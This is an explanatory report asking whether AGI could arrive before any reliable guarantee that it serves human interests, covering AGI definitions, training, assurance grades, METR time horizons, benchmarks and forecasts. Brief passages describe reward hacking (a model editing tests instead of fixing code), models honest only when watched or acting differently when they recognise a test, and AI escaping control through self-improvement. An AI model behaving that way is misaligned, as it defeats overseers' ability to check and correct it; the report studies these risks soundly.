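# Could artificial general intelligence arrive before a reliable guarantee that it will serve human interests?

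## What would count as AGI, and what would count as a reliable guarantee?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has recorded several companies' announcements that they intend to build one. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or users intend, and "alignment" also refers to research towards that aim. A reliable guarantee would mean that somebody has good grounds, in advance, for confidence that an AGI will act for people's benefit. The question is whether AGI could arrive before anyone has those grounds.

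If AGI arrives before a reliable guarantee, people will be running systems that outdo them at most kinds of thinking without knowing how those systems will behave. That worry could prove unfounded if AGI is far enough off to leave decades for the research, if a guarantee comes early, or if the first AGI turns out to be safe even though nobody could show beforehand that it would be. All three views have serious defenders, and much of their disagreement arises because neither "AGI" nor "guarantee" has one settled meaning.

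### Definitions of AGI

The term AGI dates to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in writing about military technologies. He applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists in a simpler sense, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later definitions differ mainly in how they fill in those two details.

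The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Morris and colleagues prefer several levels to a single threshold. They rate a system by breadth (narrow or general) and by depth, which they measure against adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier uses of the term, and they place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Virtuoso".

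*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test-based definition in which an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory that designers of most modern intelligence tests rely on. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI must score all 100 to count as an AGI.

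The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions. Each requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, so that a referee can judge whether it qualifies. Forecasters call the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the "weakly general" question. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Definition | Tasks | Human yardstick | Physical work |
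|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans", not further specified | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Median of adults who have the skill | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities of equal weight | A well-educated adult | Not required |
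| Metaculus, "weakly general" | A Turing test by text chat, pronoun puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT, one video game | A pass mark for each test | Not required |
| Metaculus, "general" | A two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioning, a broad academic examination, programming problems, assembly of a model car | A pass mark for each test | Required |

Researchers disagree widely about whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but objected that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably should not yet be called AGI. They placed that generation of chatbots at their lowest level,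 "Emerging AGI". On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100.

The same scale gives 57 points to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but the gaps in its profile matter more than the total. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A later model that did most office work better than people, using search tools and written notes in place of a memory, could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and still score only 90 points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure human-level AI and leave economic effects to others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) is stricter about gaps. It reasons that a severe deficit in one human faculty usually impairs the whole person, so it replaces the plain average with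 a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. One of these is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), which gives GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero.

Definitions also differ on whether a system must be deployed to count as AGI, which affects when AGI would be said to arrive. Morris and colleagues object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, when law, ethics or custom may keep a capable machine out of use for years. They would call a system AGI once it had demonstrated the required abilities. An observer who waits for employment figures to change would record a later date for the same system.

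Their own ladder also has defects. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the ladder has five grades of performance above zero but treats breadth as all or nothing. The percentiles also require data on how well skilled adults do the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the ladder, acknowledges that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and miss parts of human cognition, so nobody can yet place a system on the ladder with much precision.

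Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, doubts that better evidence could settle which definition is right. The paper tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim passed under the family that measures task performance. It failed under the ladder, the psychometric test and the view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. The result under the economic family was undecided because evidence that the systems replace labour was lacking. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. The paper argues more convincingly that whoever sets the definition also decides when AGI has arrived, and that valuations, contracts and regulation may depend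 on that decision. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from 2024 as no longer thinking of AGI as "like a moment in time".

A guarantee may become urgent before AGI arrives by anyone's definition, because particular abilities may matter more for safety than the label. Morris and colleagues note that a system at one general level can perform at a higher level on some tasks. A model that meets none of the definitions in the table could therefore be better than nearly all people at breaking into computers, or at AI research. The first skill would make it hard to contain, and the second could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work.

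### How a model gets its goals

A frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm sets these numbers, not a person. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps the network can continue almost any text, including recipes, proofs and scams, because the training text contains all of these.

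Reinforcement learning then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The network produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Grades for tone, helpfulness or harm often come from people who compare answers, usually through a second network trained to predict their preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can grade alone by checking whether the answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. Developers write down how they want a model to behave, sometimes at length, but these documents affect the model only through the examples and grades that developers derive from them, or as text put in front of a conversation. Engineers cannot write "serve human interests" into the network as a line of code, and its goals, to the extent it has any, are tendencies that scored well in training.

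A model can earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as when a programming model edits the tests instead of repairing the program. This is called reward hacking, and it at least leaves traces. But if every graded answer looks like a check, a model that is honest only when a check seems likely will earn the same grades as one that is always honest, and alignment research has to find some way to tell them apart.

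The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, long before neural networks could write. He discussed draughts programs that used their past games to adjust how they weighted different factors in play. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of "push-button war". Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing the country. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt making bottles that nobody would buy. People therefore need to give such a machine the purpose they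 really want it to pursue. They may not be able to correct it later, because it runs faster than they can follow and they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) went beyond human-level machines and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has pointed out that writers who quote the passage often omit this proviso, along with the essay's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building the machine early. Under the proviso, the machine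 arrives before the method of control and then supplies it. That works only if the machine is already docile when people ask, and Good's condition includes no way to check whether it is.

### Grades of assurance

Assurance is any evidence-based ground for confidence that a system is safe, and its strength varies widely. Mathematical proof is the strongest form. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine puts every possible list in ascending order. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, so it holds in the real world only as far as that description is accurate. A proof also requires an exact statement of the property being proved, and no such statement yet exists for "serves human interests."

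A justified numerical bound comes next, such as a demonstration that the chance of a catastrophe in a year of use is below one in a million. The number is hard to justify. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is plausible after *n* clean trials, at the usual 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a million per trial requires about three million clean trials. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will later meet, and the system must not behave differently because it recognises a test.

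A safety case is a less demanding standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. For an AI model, it might consist of three claims: that the model lacks the skill to do a certain kind of harm, that monitoring would catch the attempt if it had the skill, and that the damage would stay small if monitoring missed it. Much of the method's value is that critics can challenge each claim, but somebody still has to judge whether the claims are well supported.

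A good track record is a weaker form of assurance. It offers some assurance when future systems and tasks resemble today's, but AGI would by definition be more capable and have a wider range of tasks.

A promise is the weakest grade of guarantee because it is evidence only of what people intend. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified.

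Only a proof or a justified bound is a guarantee in the strict sense. The standard of assurance we require affects when it could be met as much as the definition of AGI affects when AGI arrives. Anyone who demands a proof and shares Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI must conclude that AGI arrived in 2023, before any guarantee was close. But someone who requires 100 points on the psychometric scale for AGI, and would accept a well-argued safety case, can reasonably think that the safety case might come first.

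All these grades of guarantee can cover the machine without covering its owners. Alignment means pursuing the goals of designers or users, so a perfectly aligned system controlled by a tyrant would do what the tyrant wants. OpenAI's charter commits the company to the research needed to make AGI safe and, under a separate heading, to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Engineers can test a model and perhaps one day prove theorems about it. No such proof is possible for a board of directors or a government, so any assurance about them has to rest on laws, ownership rules, outside scrutiny, past conduct and promises. People can change those rules, or their own behaviour, after the system exists, so a strict guarantee about owners may never come.

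Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objects to asking whether anyone will "solve" alignment in time. He argues that before the first moon launch, the interesting question would have been whether the rocket was going to reach the moon, not whether engineers had solved the rocket alignment problem. He is also not sure that the first AGI is the right thing to focus on, and suggests asking what proportion of the resources AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

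He is right that a good outcome does not require solving the problem, and his measure suits a world with many AI systems of mixed quality better than a single verdict on the first system would. However, it does little to address who owns the systems, since the purposes of a small ruling group are human purposes too. It also does not help much with the decision to launch, because the people deciding have only calculations and tests, and they learn only afterwards whether the rocket arrived. Rocket engineers could also build another vehicle after losing one, whereas people might not get a second attempt after a failed AGI.

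## How close do measurements of AI systems put AGI?

Researchers estimate the distance to AGI by measuring narrower abilities, mostly in programming and mathematics, and extrapolating the trends, because no test measures it directly. METR's trend, the best known, implies that between early 2027 and early 2028 an AI will be able to do well-specified software tasks that take a person a month, succeeding about half the time. How close that would be to AGI depends on how well AI could do the kinds of work that METR's tasks leave out.

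### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person takes to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, explains why METR needed it. AI systems soon master each benchmark (a standard test with a score), and nobody can compare scores on the harder replacement with scores on the old one. METR used the time a person takes to put easy and hard tasks on one scale.

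METR drew its tasks from three collections. One held 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, consists mainly of longer programming tasks, and the third, RE-Bench, sets AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. People with the relevant expertise did the tasks against the clock. METR then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

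ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in the person's working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

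The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first result for this 2025 model. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.4, so the formula gives 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

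The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised the set of tasks. METR corrected a modelling error in March, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%. The last two values are later readings.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
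| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | At least 16 hours |

The estimated speed of this growth depends on where the trend line begins. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, both estimated about four months, though the institute's figure was for METR's 80% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers'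 spending on computing, because spending on it can then grow only about as fast as total spending.

METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that the best models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged set. When a model passes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

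METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt, and nobody can quickly grade the choice of a research direction. Weak judgment matters for any definition of AGI that covers most professional work,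 because much of that work can't be checked against known correct answers.

### Extending the trend

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the 16 hours that METR measured in March 2026, or about 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times that measurement, or about 7 doublings. The time needed to reach either length is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes.

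| Time per doubling | Tasks of a working month | Tasks of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

This calculation starts from 16 hours, which is a lower bound. If the true value was 32 hours, every date would come one doubling time earlier. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, but the differences between the rows show that it has already changed at least once.

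The dates are for 50% success, and few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their projects. Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was about an eleventh of its horizon at 50%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio held for later models, they would reach 80% success about 14 months after the dates in the four-month row and 24 months after those in the seven-month row.

A deeper difficulty is that hours may not measure ability evenly. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may therefore take a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. People who can run a month-long project can often run a year-long one. If the same is true of AI systems, the horizon could rise quickly once they can plan, check and correct their own work.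 But long projects also require people to remember what they tried months ago and to notice when the original aim was wrong. Training offers few graded examples of either, so progress could stall instead. Nobody has enough data on long tasks to tell which will happen.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. One item in METR's *Notes* describes a review by software project maintainers of fixes written by recent AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. All the fixes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A system with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks would be remarkable, but it might still need a good deal of supervision in an ordinary office. The table above would come close to a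 forecast of AGI only if AGI were defined mainly by computer work.

### Benchmark scores

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so that old and new models share a scale even if they never took the same tests. GPT-4 stands at about 126 on this scale and GPT-5 at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The best score thus rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and by about 15 a year afterwards. (PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, leads a rival index.)

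Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past results on four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Under that explanation, progress could have sped up when the new method arrived without continuing to get faster.

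The index has no score at which a model becomes AGI, and a single total can hide uneven abilities. Lee puts Astra at a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but at 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1.

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5% among leading models. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and on 3 September Astra scored 62.7%.

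Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model, manages the model's context and carries out its moves. The foundation obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. The harness that produced the higher score used features OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts. Changing the harness therefore raised the same model's score by 37 points, more than the gain between the July and September records. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

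The lower score compares models on equal terms, while the higher one is closer to what a customer could get from the complete system. If AGI is defined by what the whole system can do, including its notes and tools, the higher score should carry weight. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it less weight because they score memory as an ability of the model. Neither score shows whether the system could learn a job over several months, since the game ends within one sitting.

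FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, had a similar history. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. The corrections may have changed the scores somewhat, but they cannot plausibly explain such a large rise.

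These results are evidence against the expectation that hard, unfamiliar problems would hold AI systems back for many years. However, a test no longer separates good models from better ones once they all score near the maximum, and models may be weakest at the abilities that still lack good tests.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All the dates in the table would come sooner if AI systems sped up AI research. AI companies hold most of the evidence about this. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

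Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used in training), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

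The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year has produced roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic had earlier published a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's calculation, which included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three such models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so anyone who follows only public releases will see the trend late.

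The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Brinsa points out that the interval allows only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

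METR's overall judgment also drew on interviews and evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors were important in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the speed-up, not of the research. If progress now runs at 2.0 times the old rate, a simple reading is that AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and that the rate would be about 1.2 without it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program and now try many more of them. Another said hiring was probably the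 biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much to credit to AI, so the 80% should not be treated as precise.

In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the reported gain is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for a training run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast.

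METR's largest reservation is that the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The useless test designs in METR's update two weeks later give that warning some support. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have made the acceleration look larger than it was. On the other hand, further automation could make progress faster than METR estimated.

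Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement either. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that there was no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this, because its view had changed several times as more information came in. A company that permanently doubles its speed halves the wait for any given advance. But an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would require each generation of models to raise the speed again, and one year of data is too little to show that.

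Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say where a redaction mattered but couldn't reveal the redacted content, so the public has to rely on its judgment. That judgment deserves some trust because METR wasn't paid for the work and had reasons to protect its reputation, though it acknowledges that it depends on companies for access.

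The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

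ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other laboratories how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

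Anthropic had already reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The first figure counts code, which is a poor guide to progress when good ideas or computing power are scarce. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's *Progress Report* notes that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while METR's follow-up study suggests that newer tools speed them up. Some programmers refused to join the follow-up, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. The study therefore lost the cases in which AI helped most, and probably understated the benefit.

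OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

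When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep its AI agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Even so, the main ideas behind Astra came mostly from people, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report says scores on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, a far smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic.

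OpenAI's success rates give a rough version of METR's curve for real research. If we use three hours and six hours to represent the two bands, the formula given earlier puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, but it was much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Mythos Preview in March. If it kept growing at that pace from October, it would reach a working month around May 2029 and a working year in late 2030, at least two years later than in the four-month row of the table.

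Four percentages are weak evidence for such dates. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the figures understate progress. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

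## When do forecasters expect AGI, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 run from the end of that year to the middle of the century. The detailed forecast with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a standing panel. The median was 2050 among the panel's experts, who are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, and 2047 among its "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

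The table also includes Metaculus's two questions, a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, and statements by the heads of AI companies. The company heads' statements come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which calls for some caution because it reports the AI Impacts survey's median as 2040 instead of 2047.

| Forecaster | Date made | What they forecast | Condition | Forecast |
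|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (median chance 80%) | 2050 |
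| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of written tests and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembly of a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
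| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | All occupations can be fully automated | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI | xAI expands its infrastructure | End of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI | None | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | None | February to August 2027 |
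| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | None | About 50% by 2030 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so its overall forecast is later than those dates suggest. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of it arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance before 2065. Their overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 and would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

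The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although both came from the same population of researchers. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably take over every occupation. The wording of the question therefore moved the answer by more than the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. Lee (2026), in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which makes nine or ten predictions every autumn for the following year. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions afterwards, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten, but without a definition nobody can say what would make this one a miss.

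Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", but he did not define the term or give a date. He said that the next year would matter greatly. According to Common Dreams, he expects coming models to be able to automate AI research and improve themselves, and he warned that people could lose control of the result. He thought a good outcome was possible, but only if the whole industry left its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected Wang's premise, saying, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Wang's view carries some weight because he has seen unreleased models and his critics have not, but he did not say which results had persuaded him.

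### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones on the way to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This third milestone is the closest to AGI, but it is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, which compare AI with a typical skilled or well-educated adult.

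In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated three trends to forecast when the automated coder would arrive: METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight. They trusted time horizons less than before because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

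An uplift of 1 means that AI does not help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which a company could do without its engineers, and *d* the time in which (*u* − 1) doubles, the wait is:

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

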